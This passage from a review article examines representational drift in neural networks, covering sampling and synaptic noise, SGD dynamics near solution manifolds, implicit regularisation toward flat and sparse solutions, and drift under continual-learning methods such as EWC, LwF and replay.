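Here vᵣ and vₛ are the input variances in the two represented directions, and the sum runs over the variances vₖ of all the ignored directions. If every represented direction has variance 1 and every ignored direction has a small variance v, the total drift rate for one representation is about η³v²(m − 1)(n − m)/8. Doubling the variance of the ignored inputs makes drift four times faster, doubling the number of ignored directions makes it twice as fast, and removing those directions stops it.

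Pashakhanloo derived corresponding formulas for three other networks. One was a linear autoencoder, which squeezes its inputs through a narrow hidden layer and reconstructs them. Another used similarity matching, a learning rule that pushes the similarities between outputs toward those between inputs. Both represent the same high-variance directions as Oja's network, and both stop drifting when there is no input to ignore. But the pattern of drift depends on the learning rule as well as the task. According to the formulas, as long as the ignored inputs are weak, the directions with the largest variance rotate fastest under Oja's rule and slowest under similarity matching.

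The last of the three was a two-layer network trained by SGD with weight decay to compute a given linear function of its inputs. In this network, the ignored inputs add to drift that would occur without them. If the function depends on 10 of 100 input directions, and the other 90 have a variance of 0.1, those 90 speed up drift by about 38 percent.

In a test with handwritten digits, Pashakhanloo reduced each image to 20 numbers and varied how many dimensions the network could represent. As the number of dimensions rose, drift first sped up and then slowed, reaching zero when the network could represent all 20. A larger representation has more ways to rotate, but it leaves fewer input dimensions for the network to ignore.

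All these formulas are for linear networks. Pashakhanloo also trained a nonlinear network with ten hidden units to report a position on a ring from eight inputs, six of which were pure noise. Each hidden unit came to respond to one stretch of the ring. Between 1.25 million and 5 million training steps, the arrangement of these stretches changed, but the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable. Stronger noise in the irrelevant inputs again made the representations change faster. The network is small, but the result shows that the effect does not require a hidden layer that can be rotated freely.

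### Drift from noisy synapses

Synapses in the brain also change for reasons other than the last stimulus. Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023) made such changes the main source of noise in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*. Their networks perform similarity matching by combining Hebbian connections from inputs to outputs with anti-Hebbian connections between outputs, which make neurons that are active together suppress each other. They added independent Gaussian noise, with a strength set by σ², to every weight update.

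In the linear version, the representations rotate together at a rate of about (ησ²/4) Σ 1/vᵢ², where vᵢ are the variances of the represented input directions. Low-variance directions dominate this sum. In one simulation with variances of 4.5, 3.5 and 1, the direction with the lowest variance accounts for 88 percent of it. The representation of any one stimulus wandered over the surface of a sphere, but the similarities between stimuli were almost the same 50,000 steps later.

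The nonlinear version suggests how a network whose only exact symmetry is swapping units could drift gradually. Qin and colleagues required the outputs to be non-negative and used stimuli arranged on a ring, so each neuron responded to one stretch of the ring, its receptive field. With synaptic noise, the receptive fields slid slowly around the ring, and neurons temporarily fell silent. Neurons can trade places by passing through arrangements that are nearly as good as the best one. Their receptive fields do not move independently. When Qin and colleagues simulated fields that did, using steps of the same sizes, those fields covered the ring less evenly. They also report that similarities were preserved in the animal recordings they analysed.

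For a single neuron on the ring, they found a diffusion rate of about η²/2 + 8ησ². The second term comes from synaptic noise. The first comes from sampling noise, and here it grows with the square of the learning rate η instead of the cube. This is because each stimulus pulls the neuron's receptive field towards itself, so sampling noise moves the network along the solution manifold directly, without first pushing it off the manifold. Pashakhanloo gives the general rule that the rate grows with η² if sampling noise has a component along the manifold at the solution, and with η³ if it does not. The cubic law therefore holds only for particular networks, and a deep network need not follow it.

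Pashakhanloo also added synaptic noise to Oja's network, with variance ησ² per update, to see whether the two kinds of noise can be told apart. The predictions for the two kinds differ in several respects.

| In Oja's network | Sampling noise | Gaussian synaptic noise |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with the learning rate | η³ | η |
| Rotation in different directions | Generally at different rates | At equal rates |
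| Effect of stronger ignored inputs | Faster drift | None |
| Effect of a larger representation, with the inputs fixed | Faster drift at first, then slower | Faster drift throughout |

Synaptic noise becomes the main cause once σ exceeds roughly ηv√(n − m), where v is the variance of the ignored inputs. For small learning rates this threshold is low, so even weak synaptic noise can hide the drift caused by learning. Unequal rotation rates (second row) indicate sampling noise only if one already knows the learning rule, because in the similarity-matching networks of Qin and colleagues, synaptic noise alone also rotates different directions at different rates. Changing the strength of the irrelevant inputs seems a better test. Pashakhanloo suggests doing this with animals that have to pick out one odour among distractors, and found no existing study that had tested it.

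### Weights that keep moving in deep networks

In deep networks, most of the relevant evidence concerns weights. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five kinds of convolutional image classifier fully trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The weights kept moving even though performance had converged. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as kᶜ, where k is the number of steps. In a plain random walk c is 1, but here it generally was not, so physicists would call the movement anomalous diffusion. In further runs with one of the classifiers, changing the learning rate, the batch size or the momentum (a running average of past gradients that SGD often uses) alone changed the exponent.

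Kunin and colleagues explain this differently from the random-walk theory, even though it looks like the walk that theory predicts with a different exponent. They approximate the loss around the trained network by a bowl and assume that sampling noise is proportional to the curvature, so flat directions receive no noise. In this model the weights move in the curved directions, where they overshoot and swing back like a damped spring. A larger learning rate makes them swing back more, which lowers the exponent and slows their overall travel, the opposite of what η³ would suggest.

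The two results need not conflict, because they concern different directions. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov calculated movement along the solution manifold, and Kunin and colleagues modelled movement across it. Their formula predicted the length of single steps very accurately for a range of settings, which they took as evidence that the network stays in one bowl of the loss surface. Movement that is later reversed within the bowl is fluctuation rather than drift, even if the distance is still growing when the measurement stops. Growing distance in weight space is therefore weak evidence for drift, although the network may also move slowly along flat directions.

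The exponent also changes during training. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (Chen, Qu and Gong, 2020) found that weights at first spread faster than in a random walk and later more slowly. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) attributes the late slowdown to the shape of the loss. It compares SGD to a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the low-loss settings are the pores. In this picture, large flat regions act as traps because the network can spend a long time in one without moving far.

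They fitted the distance travelled (not its square) to a power of the number of steps, so a plain random walk has an exponent of 0.5. They continued to train three small language models on the stories the models had originally learned from, and the exponents were 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49. The largest model, with 33 million weights, had the exponent of 0.49 and moved almost exactly as a random walk would. The other two needed more than eight times as many steps to double their distance, compared with four times for a random walk. For three image classifiers, fine-tuned and then trained with SGD at a low learning rate, the exponents were between 0.001 and 0.004, so these networks had practically stopped spreading.

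So the random walk describes the late movement of some deep networks reasonably well and others badly. Even the largest of these language models is tiny by current standards, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker warn that their theory does not properly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. A larger limitation is that all three studies tracked weights rather than representations. Weights can move without changing any representation of the training inputs, and a small movement in a sensitive direction can change the representations a lot. A direct test would track the hidden activity for a fixed set of inputs at several constant learning rates and check whether the squared angle grows in proportion to the number of steps.

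The usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training complicates such a test. If the cubic law holds, cutting the rate to a tenth slows drift a thousandfold. A network could then appear to have settled on one solution only because its steps have become too small to produce noticeable drift.

### Flat directions that hold SGD in place

A more basic objection is that SGD may be unable to move along flat directions. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Mace studied models with only one or two weights, whose prediction is the input multiplied by a polynomial in the weights. They proved that in these models the variance of the sampling noise at a minimum is proportional to the curvature of the loss. Both are zero in a degenerate direction, so the noise does not push SGD along it, and the direction should be "sticky".

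They then compared two loss landscapes, each with two weights. Both have a line of equally good solutions, like the floor of a valley, with one point where the loss is flattest. In the first landscape, the valley walls curve upwards normally. Batches pushed the weights slightly up the walls, where the slope also has a component along the valley, and the weights zigzagged to the flattest point. In the second, the walls are flat to a higher order, so the curvature on the valley floor is zero in every direction. The weights approached the line under SGD and stopped, remaining at a constant distance from the flattest point for the rest of the run, although there was no barrier between them and that point.

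Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found no push along the manifold at a solution, but their network still drifts because noise can move it off the manifold in curved directions. Stickiness in the strong sense requires a solution with no such directions. The trained classifiers that Kunin and colleagues examined did have them, and the researchers measured the curvature in 30 such directions. Corlouer and Mace stress that a model with two weights is far from a real network, and say that the conditions under which noise is proportional to curvature are not precisely known for more realistic models. The proportionality can fail, at least for a Hebbian rule, since sampling noise moves the single neuron of Qin and colleagues directly along the solutions.

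Besides curved directions, there also has to be noise at the solution. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer networks with no nonlinear step that learn to imitate a fixed linear function, and tracked how strongly the network had learned each component of that function. The noise in a component peaks before the network has fully learned it and then falls to zero, so the learned strength settles at a single value. If the training targets contain random errors, called label noise, the noise persists and the learned strength keeps varying around its best value. The theory assumes that the weights of successive layers are aligned and balanced, but experiments without these assumptions gave qualitatively similar results.

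A perfectly fitted network without weight decay or label noise should therefore not drift, however large its solution manifold. The networks that drift in these studies all have something that makes the weight updates differ from example to example: weight decay in the copying network, ignored inputs in the networks with too few outputs, or added noise in the synapses. Language models probably have such differences too, because the same beginning of a sentence can continue in many ways, so no setting of the weights predicts every next word with certainty.

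The zigzag in the first landscape is harder to reconcile with the random-walk view. Sampling noise set the weights moving along a line of equally good solutions, but they moved steadily towards the flattest point, as they would under directed drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov could treat drift as a pure random walk because all points on their manifold are equivalent by rotation and have the same curvature.

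## The view that drift moves toward flatter and sparser solutions

The zigzag towards the flattest point is an example of directed drift, which is movement along the solution manifold that steadily changes some property of the solution. This is possible because solutions with the same loss can differ in other properties, such as flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Implicit regularisation is a bias towards some of these solutions that comes from the noise in training rather than from a term in the loss. On the directed view, this bias slowly moves a trained network towards flatter solutions. In some networks these solutions are also sparser, which means that fewer units respond.

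### How noise moves the weights to lower curvature

*Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with a model that has only two weights, x and y, and the loss L = (xy)². The loss is zero wherever y is zero, so the x-axis is the floor of a valley of equally good solutions. The curvature across the valley, the second derivative of L with respect to y, is 2x², so it falls from 18 at x = 3 to 2 at x = 1.

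If noise pushes the weights from the floor at (3, 0) to (3, 0.1), the gradient is 2x²y = 1.8 in the y direction and 2xy² = 0.06 in the x direction. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it mostly returns the weights to the floor, but it also makes x slightly smaller. If the noise pushes the other way, to (3, −0.1), the gradient in y is −1.8, but the gradient in x is still 0.06 because y is squared. Over many steps, the movements across the valley cancel, while the movements along it add up, always towards smaller x, where the curvature is lower.

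The same two-stage mechanism rotates the hidden layer of the copying network, but in that network the small movements along the manifold have no consistent direction.

The bias can be weak compared with the noise. If every step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both weights, x falls by an average of about 0.000017 per step at x = 3. Over 10,000 steps the bias lowers x by about 0.17, while the noise alone typically moves x by about 1 in either direction. A single run can therefore spend a long time in the steeper part of the valley. When Ratzon and colleagues simulated this loss, the weights wandered in both directions along the valley floor but spread further into the flatter part.

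### What each kind of noise minimises

In a network with many weights, the eigenvalues of the Hessian replace the single curvature. At the point (3, 0) in the example, they are 18 and 0. A solution is flat if its eigenvalues are small, but they can be small in different ways, and the kind of noise determines which of them training reduces.

The two kinds of noise that matter most here are label noise, which is redrawn at each step, and update noise, which changes each weight directly, like the synaptic noise in the Hebbian networks.

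In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) analysed label noise in networks that minimise squared error and fit their training data perfectly. They proved that such a network stays where it is only if the average squared length of the gradient of its output with respect to the weights is at a local minimum on the solution manifold. At zero loss, this average is half the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the Hessian.

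*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, in the limit of a very small learning rate. Under label noise, the weights move steadily along the manifold in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian, with no random walk on that timescale. When the noise in the updates is equally strong in all directions, the weights follow a random walk, with an added push that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues.

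Halving an eigenvalue of 18 lowers the sum of the eigenvalues by 9, while halving one of 0.02 lowers it by only 0.01. Either change lowers the sum of the logarithms by 0.69. Label noise therefore acts mainly on the steepest directions, while update noise can drive eigenvalues that are already small to zero. Similarly, in the valley, moving from x = 3 to x = 1 makes the push from update noise three times stronger and the push from label noise three times weaker.

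Directed drift can also change a network's outputs for new inputs. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to fit a curve to 12 points. Five networks trained without label noise from different starting weights all fitted the points but produced different, irregular curves between them, while ten trained with label noise all produced simple curves. In a similar experiment, the network fitted its points early on, but its curve became shorter and simpler only much later, with little further change in the training loss.

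Few networks train with deliberate errors in their targets. However, Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to including every input twice with contradictory targets, and they conjecture that any data too difficult to fit perfectly might have a similar effect. If they are right, this would apply to language models, which cannot fit their training text perfectly.

### Training long after the loss has levelled off

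Ratzon and colleagues tested whether implicit regularisation produces drift in a network that predicts what a simulated agent will see next. The agent travels along a corridor whose walls have a fixed random texture, and its heading varies slightly. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and receives the agent's velocity and current view as input. The researchers trained it by gradient descent with update noise and continued long after the loss had levelled off.

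Many hidden units came to respond at particular positions in the corridor, much as place cells do. While the loss stayed the same, these positions changed, and the fraction of active units (those that respond to at least one input) slowly fell. The units that stayed active became more selective on average, which helps explain how the network could lose units without getting worse at its task. Ratzon and colleagues measured selectivity by spatial information, which is how much a unit's activity reveals about the agent's position. A unit that responds equally everywhere carries 0 bits, and one that responds equally strongly throughout a quarter of the corridor and nowhere else carries 2 bits. All of these changes gradually slowed.

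They then ran 1,151 simulations with different learning rules, activation functions, kinds of noise and tasks, including arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. The randomly configured networks had 100 hidden units and trained for 10 million steps. In all but a negligible few simulations, the loss fell quickly, and a much slower directed movement followed. The effect on the active units depended on how the network trained.

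| Training | Fraction of active units after the loss levels off |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent without noise | No change |
| Gradient descent with update noise | Falls |
| SGD with label noise | Falls much less, but units respond to fewer inputs |
| Adam or RMSprop, no added noise | Falls |
| Stochastic error descent | Falls |

The first row confirms that the movement needs noise. Stochastic error descent has noise built in because it changes the weights at random and keeps or reverses each change according to its effect on the loss. The result for Adam and RMSprop is less obvious. Both use a running average of each weight's squared gradients, which Ratzon and colleagues suggest acts as noise close to the solution manifold. They did not test this separately, but it would be worth testing because Adam and its variants are the usual optimisers for language models.

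A comparison of 362 simulations supports the theory's distinction between the two kinds of noise. Label noise lowered the sum of the eigenvalues and update noise did not, while update noise reduced the number of non-zero eigenvalues. This also explains the difference in active units. If a ReLU unit is silent for every training input, small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss, so all the rows of the Hessian that belong to it are zero. For a unit with ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights, that is 21 rows. Silencing units is thus an effective way to remove small eigenvalues, which is what update noise favours. Label noise mostly left the units active but made each respond to fewer inputs. (Both changes count as sparser activity, and one of the paper's reviewers complained that the text did not always make clear which of them it meant.)

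In a further 178 simulations that differed only in the strength of the noise, the time units took to fall silent varied by orders of magnitude, but every network that had stopped changing by the end of training reached the same sparseness. The strength of the noise therefore affects how fast a network becomes sparse but not its final sparseness, which is hard to explain if drift has no preferred direction.

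### Sparse solutions may simply be more common

Sparseness can also increase without any push towards flatter solutions. In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) simulated drift as pure diffusion among weight settings that give exactly the right output. Their main network had 15 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and one output, and had to produce the right output for eight input patterns. A neuron's activity was zero if its input current was negative, rose in proportion to the current up to a limit of 5, and then stayed at 5. They call neurons with activity between 0 and 5 "engaged", because only they respond to a small change in current.

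Far more weight settings produce a representation with many silent or saturated neurons than one with few, because a neuron has an activity of exactly 2 only when its input current is exactly 2, but is silent at any negative current. A random walk that is equally likely to be at any of these settings will therefore spend most of its time at the sparse ones. In the simulations, the fraction of engaged neurons fell at first and then stayed low, while which neurons were engaged kept changing. Ratzon and colleagues had seen much the same sequence, so falling activity does not by itself prove that noise is pushing a network towards flatness.

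The representations were also more robust after drift. Random changes to the weights caused smaller output errors than they had just after learning, because the output of silent and saturated neurons does not respond to small changes in their input. But such neurons provide no gradient, and large weights made it harder for the network to learn anything new. Natrajan and Fitzgerald solved this by moving the neurons back into the engaged range for each new input before learning began. When the network then learned patterns in sequence, periods of drift between them reduced the damage that new learning did to older memories.

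It is doubtful how far this explanation applies to ordinary artificial networks, because it depends on how large the weights can become. In the main simulations, the weights grew until they reached an imposed limit, and when that limit was low and there was no bias, densely engaged solutions were more common. Weight decay counteracts this growth, but it does not rule the explanation out, because Natrajan and Fitzgerald found that a negative bias can make sparse activity common even when the weights are small.

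Under update noise, the two explanations are similar. In the valley of the earlier example, the loss stays below 0.09 as long as y is within 0.1 of the floor at x = 3, or within 0.3 at x = 1. The flatter stretch around x = 1 therefore has three times as many nearly perfect settings for the same length of floor, and weights that wander at random among such settings will be found there more often. The push towards lower curvature here also comes from the number of available settings, though it depends on near-solutions, whereas Natrajan and Fitzgerald count exact ones. Counting cannot explain the movement under label noise in the same way, because the theory for that case does not include a random walk.

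### How far flatness explains sparseness

The evidence linking flat solutions to sparse ones is narrow so far. Ratzon and colleagues say they established the link only for networks with a single hidden layer and no recurrent connections, trained with update or label noise, and they expect activity to change differently in other architectures. A deep network might reach a flatter solution without silencing any units. Poungtubtim, Brady and Serences (2026), in *Representational drift helps neural networks find stable and sparse solutions*, report that recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, became sparser and more robust to noise as they drifted on a visual memory task. This is weak support for the link, because the report is a conference abstract that has no figures and does not mention curvature.

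The theory does not fully cover the simulations either. Li and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth and that the Hessian has the same number of non-zero eigenvalues everywhere on the manifold. ReLU networks do not have a smooth loss, and each unit that falls silent changes the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The theorem can therefore explain why small eigenvalues shrink, but it does not strictly apply when they reach zero.

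A more general objection is that flatness depends on how the network is parameterized. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large without changing the function.

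A single ReLU unit shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in flatness. Let its incoming weight be u and its outgoing weight w, and let the network learn to return 1 for an input of 1, with the loss (wu − 1)². The loss is zero whenever wu = 1, and the trace of the Hessian there, a measure of sharpness, is 2(u² + w²). The trace is 4 when both weights are 1, but 200.02 when u = 10 and w = 0.1. Flatness therefore cannot, on its own, explain why one network generalises better than another. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes this as a critical limitation, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

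The objection matters less for an account of drift, which has to explain where the weights go, not how well the network generalises. SGD updates the actual weights, so label noise would move the single unit from the sharp solution towards the flat one even though its function does not improve. The example does show that the trace can fall without any interesting change in the code, since here the unit's activity only shrinks from 10 to 1. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is a safer measure because the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues describe cannot change it, and it falls when units go silent.

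### The random walk as a last phase

Ratzon and colleagues divide noisy learning into three phases. The phases overlap, but their durations differ so much that one usually dominates.

| Phase | Length | Performance | Overall activity, such as sparseness | Responses of single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Short | Changing | Changing | Changing |
| Directed drift | Long | Steady | Changing | Changing |
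| Null drift | Endless | Steady | Steady | Changing |

Null drift is a random walk among solutions that are equally good and equally flat, so the random-walk view may correctly describe the last phase. The copying network has no directed phase because all its solutions are equally flat, but the Hebbian networks of Qin and colleagues do have one. When Ratzon and colleagues ran the published code for these networks, units kept falling silent long after the loss had levelled off, and then the fraction of active units became constant. Qin and colleagues had concentrated on this later, stable period. Ratzon and colleagues suspect that most animal studies did too, because the animals had already spent a long time in the same surroundings. They found falling activity in hippocampal recordings that began earlier.

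The theory also explains the order of the phases. Under label noise, directed movement per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate η, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η². In the copying network, the squared distance covered by the random walk grows at a rate proportional to η³ per step, so the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η³. At η = 0.005, the walk is therefore 200 times slower, apart from constants that differ between networks. The phases are less clearly separated under update noise, which causes both the random walk and the directed movement.

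The geometry of the representations may change in the same order. For a two-layer linear network trained on squared error, the trace of the Hessian is a weighted sum of the squared hidden activity and the squared readout weights. Minimising such a sum gives hidden layers that are unique up to rotation, reflection and overall scale, as in the minimum representation-norm solutions of Braun and colleagues. Label noise should therefore first change the distances between the inputs' hidden representations, then leave the network in a region where those representations can only rotate. In that case, the view that drift merely changes coordinates would hold only for the last phase, after the directed one.

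A researcher with enough checkpoints can distinguish directed drift from null drift by testing whether sparseness or curvature predicts the order in which the checkpoints were saved. During null drift, neither does. A stronger test would be to take a network that has settled, move it to a denser solution with the same loss and continue training. The network should return to its earlier sparseness if that level is preferred, and otherwise wander from its new position. If the task keeps changing slightly, however, a steady trend need not end, and for this reason Ratzon and colleagues think that directed drift may be normal for networks outside the laboratory.

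Even if a network returned to the same sparseness, this would not show whether noise pushes it there or whether sparse solutions are simply more common. Natrajan and Fitzgerald predict that the input currents of silent neurons drift far below the threshold and vary widely. Nobody has yet tested this in brain regions that drift, but the currents are easy to measure in an artificial network. Label noise would make the comparison especially clear, because a ReLU unit that is silent for every training input then has a gradient of zero. Without weight decay or momentum, its weights should stop changing and its currents should stay where they were when it fell silent, whereas under free diffusion they would keep spreading.

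## The view that drift comes from learning other things

In the accounts so far, a network learns one task and then drifts because noisy training on that task continues. Animals, however, keep learning new things with the same synapses, and so does any network that trains on one task after another. On the fourth view, this new learning causes drift by displacing what the network already knows. Devalle, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage*, start from models of memory in which storing a new memory partly erases older ones. This overwriting makes the activity patterns for similar inputs less alike over time. Devalle and colleagues therefore expect drift wherever a circuit keeps learning or storing memories.

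Learning from a new input can move the representation of an old one, even in a linear layer h = Ux. A gradient step on a new input x₂ of length 1 changes U by gx₂ᵀ, where g is the resulting change in the hidden vector of x₂. The same step moves the hidden vector of an old input x₁ by g multiplied by the inner product of x₁ and x₂, so the old vector stays where it was only if that product is zero. For x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the product is 0.6, so the old vector moves 60 percent as far as the new one, in the same direction.

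The effect on the old task depends on its readout. If the readout uses only hidden unit 1, a step that changes unit 2 leaves the old output unaffected, and nothing reverses the change. A step that changes unit 1 makes the old output wrong, and the network begins to forget the old task unless further training corrects the error. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe both cases. In the first, the network learns the new task in the null space of the old readout, the directions of activity that don't affect that readout. In the second, new learning interferes with the old task, and "active maintenance" repairs performance without necessarily restoring the old representation. They conclude that drift is a by-product of balancing the ability to retain old tasks (stability) against the ability to learn new ones (plasticity).

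Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, suggest that drift may also be useful. Their argument relies on the hypothesis that the neurons most excitable at a given time store new memories. If this pool keeps changing, memories from different times end up in different neurons and interfere less. Drift could also link memories, because an old memory that the animal revisits would be rewritten into the current pool, alongside what the animal is learning now. Memories it never revisits would fade. Driscoll and colleagues present this as a proposal, and say it is unknown whether drift has a function or is a nuisance the brain has to overcome.

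### Four ways to train on a sequence of tasks

If learning other things causes drift, the amount of drift should depend on how a network protects its old tasks. Si and Qin tested this with four methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn tasks in sequence without forgetting.

Naive sequential training uses only the current task's data and does nothing to protect earlier tasks. For each earlier task, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)² to the loss. This pulls each weight θₖ toward θₖ*, its value after that task, and pulls more strongly if the weight was more important for the task, as measured by Fₖ. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) copies the network before each new task and trains the network to match the copy's outputs for the old classes, using only the new task's inputs. Experience replay stores some examples from earlier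 tasks and mixes them into later training.

Van der Veldt and colleagues had predicted that penalties on weight changes would suppress drift, whereas replay and methods that preserve outputs, such as LwF, would allow it. They also expected drift under methods that confine new learning to the null space of old tasks.

Si and Qin trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on 20 tasks in a row, each with five classes of ImageNet photographs. After every task they saved a checkpoint and recorded its responses to the same held-out images from the first task. They ran ten networks for each condition. They replaced batch normalisation because it stores running averages of past activity, which shift when the data change, and that shift could be mistaken for drift. At test time they gave the network each image's task label and limited its choice to that task's five classes.

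| Method | What it holds in place | Learning of new tasks | Representation of first-task images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Nothing | Good | Changes, and the network forgets the task |
| EWC | Important weights | Poor | Almost frozen |
| LwF | Outputs for old classes | Continues | Drifts at an intermediate rate |
| Replay | Performance on stored examples | Good | Drifts steadily |

Replay gives the clearest case of drift. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, while the similarity between checkpoints fell smoothly as the number of tasks between them grew. Similarity fell this way at all four stages of the network that Si and Qin examined. LwF retained old tasks better than naive training but less well than replay.

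The EWC result is harder to interpret. Si and Qin set λ to 500,000 and kept a separate penalty for every earlier task, so 19 penalties restrained the weights during the last task. The representations may have stayed frozen because EWC prevents drift, as predicted, or only because the network learned too little to disturb them. Si and Qin call this setting a "freezing reference" for that reason. They also did not match the four methods for retention, new learning or the distance the weights moved, so the table does not rank the methods by how much drift each causes for a given amount of learning.

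### What changed in the image classifier

Among the methods that both learned and drifted, later stages changed faster than earlier ones. Si and Qin think this is because later layers hold features more specific to each task. Early features such as edges are useful for almost any photograph, so new tasks require less change to them.

The distances between images were much more stable than the activity pattern for any one image. Under replay, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97 in the last three stages, and CKA between the first and last checkpoints was about 0.68 to 0.80. The correlations between activity patterns for the same image fell substantially over the same period. Much of this drift was therefore a change of coordinates, but not all of it, because a pure rotation would have kept CKA at 1.

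These CKA values may be somewhat too high, because Si and Qin used the ordinary version of the measure, which is biased upwards when units far outnumber inputs. Even the smallest of the four stages has 25,088 activations per image. The bias should be smaller than the formula for random activity implies, because real activity varies in far fewer directions than independent noise. Its size could be estimated by recomputing the values with a debiased version of CKA.

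The first stage is an exception. Its activity patterns changed more slowly than those of later stages, but its CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints and varied widely among networks. This may be because all images evoke much the same activity there. That shared activity would keep each image's pattern similar from one checkpoint to the next, but CKA subtracts it and compares only the differences between images. If so, the first stage has the least stable geometry of all the stages.

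A more serious gap is that the experiments don't isolate the cause of the drift. Replay networks also kept training on stored images from old tasks, in noisy batches and with weight decay, and the learning rate returned to a high value of 0.2 at the start of each task. By the accounts in the previous two sections, such training could produce drift without any new task. The experiments lack a control network trained for the same number of steps, on the same schedule, with only the first task's images. The difference in drift between that network and the replay network would be the part due to learning other things. Si and Qin acknowledge that random fluctuations or the distance the weights travelled could account for some of the differences they saw.

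Other evidence on whether new tasks speed up drift is thin and conflicting. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work by Pashakhanloo as evidence that new tasks speed up drift in artificial networks, but Pashakhanloo studied irrelevant inputs that arrive together with relevant ones, not in a separate context as a new task's inputs would. Van der Veldt and colleagues also cite recordings by Elyasaf et al. in which exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift for a familiar one.

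### Drift in the timing of activity

Si and Qin repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, whose activity unfolds over time. The network had 256 hidden units and learned 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests for animals. In each trial it had to hold still, receive a stimulus, sometimes wait, and then respond. In "Go" tasks it responded in the direction of the stimulus, and in "Anti" tasks it responded in the opposite direction.

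With naive training, performance on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. Replay with 300 stored trials per earlier task kept almost every accuracy at 0.95 or higher. The few exceptions were mostly brief, such as worse performance on Go tasks just after the network learned an Anti task.

For one Go task, Si and Qin measured how well activity correlated between checkpoints, where 1 means no change in pattern. At the largest gap, 17 tasks, the correlation was 0.59 for whole trajectories (the activity of all units throughout a trial), about 0.63 for each unit's average activity, and about 0.43 for the time course of single units. Units therefore tended to keep their overall level of activity while changing when in the trial they were active. The order of events was better preserved than one would expect from these correlations. Activity during one phase of a trial still resembled activity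 during the same phase at distant checkpoints, though less as the gap grew.

These results show drift under replay in a second architecture, but they do not extend the comparison of methods to it, because EWC and LwF did not learn the task sequence reliably enough in the recurrent network for Si and Qin to interpret the drift. Si and Qin also used only one task order.

### Holding an old representation still

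Because comparing methods changes many things at once, Si and Qin kept replay as the method and added a penalty on drift. After the first task, they stored the activity of the network's last two stages for a fixed set of first-task images. During all later tasks, they penalized the squared distance between current and stored activity, and they varied the strength of this penalty.

A stronger penalty on changes to the first task's representation reduced drift but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Across penalty strengths, networks that had drifted further by the end had also learned new tasks better. The penalty left accuracy on the first task intact but had no visible benefit, because replay is enough to protect that task in this setting.

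The experiment shows that one way of suppressing drift impairs new learning, but not that drift helps. Si and Qin point out that the penalty changes the optimisation problem and may block useful changes for reasons unrelated to drift. Shared weights make this likely, because an update that would help with a new image is penalised if it also moves the response to an old one. Si and Qin also leave open whether another way of anchoring could suppress drift with less harm to new learning.

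Such a method seems possible because the penalty was stricter than the old task required. Choosing among five classes depends on at most five directions in the last layer's activity, but the penalty applied to movement in every direction.

### Movement that the old readout ignores

In *Keep Moving*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) measured the two kinds of movement separately. They trained an image classifier on a ten-class task and then on ten more tasks, keeping each old readout fixed. The layer before the readout had 128 units. Changes in at most ten directions could affect the first readout's output, so its null space had at least 118 dimensions.

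Researchers compared LwF, EWC, a method similar to EWC, replay and a variant of replay. At settings that gave roughly equal accuracy on the first task, methods that allowed more movement in the null space learned the last task better. EWC and the similar method restricted movement both inside and outside the null space when their penalties were strong, which reduced their plasticity. The two replay methods lost no plasticity, even when they retained the first task very well. They preserved performance on old tasks without adjusting the old readouts, so a readout doesn't always need adjusting to stay accurate as representations drift.

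This is better evidence than the comparison by Si and Qin, because the methods were roughly matched for retention. It is still a correlation, so Anthes and colleagues also controlled the movement directly. They trained a linear network with 11 hidden units to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. During the second task they split each update to the hidden layer into a part that would change the first readout's output, which they multiplied by α, and a part in that readout's null space, which they multiplied by β.

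With α = 0 and β = 1, the network retained the first task about as well as if its hidden weights had been frozen, and learned the second as well as a network without restrictions. Lowering β made the second task harder to learn without improving retention of the first. A deep nonlinear network gave similar results, with a slight loss of plasticity at α = 0. For that network, Anthes and colleagues could only estimate the relevant directions from the old task's gradients, and they had to repeat the estimate every 200 steps because it became outdated as the weights changed.

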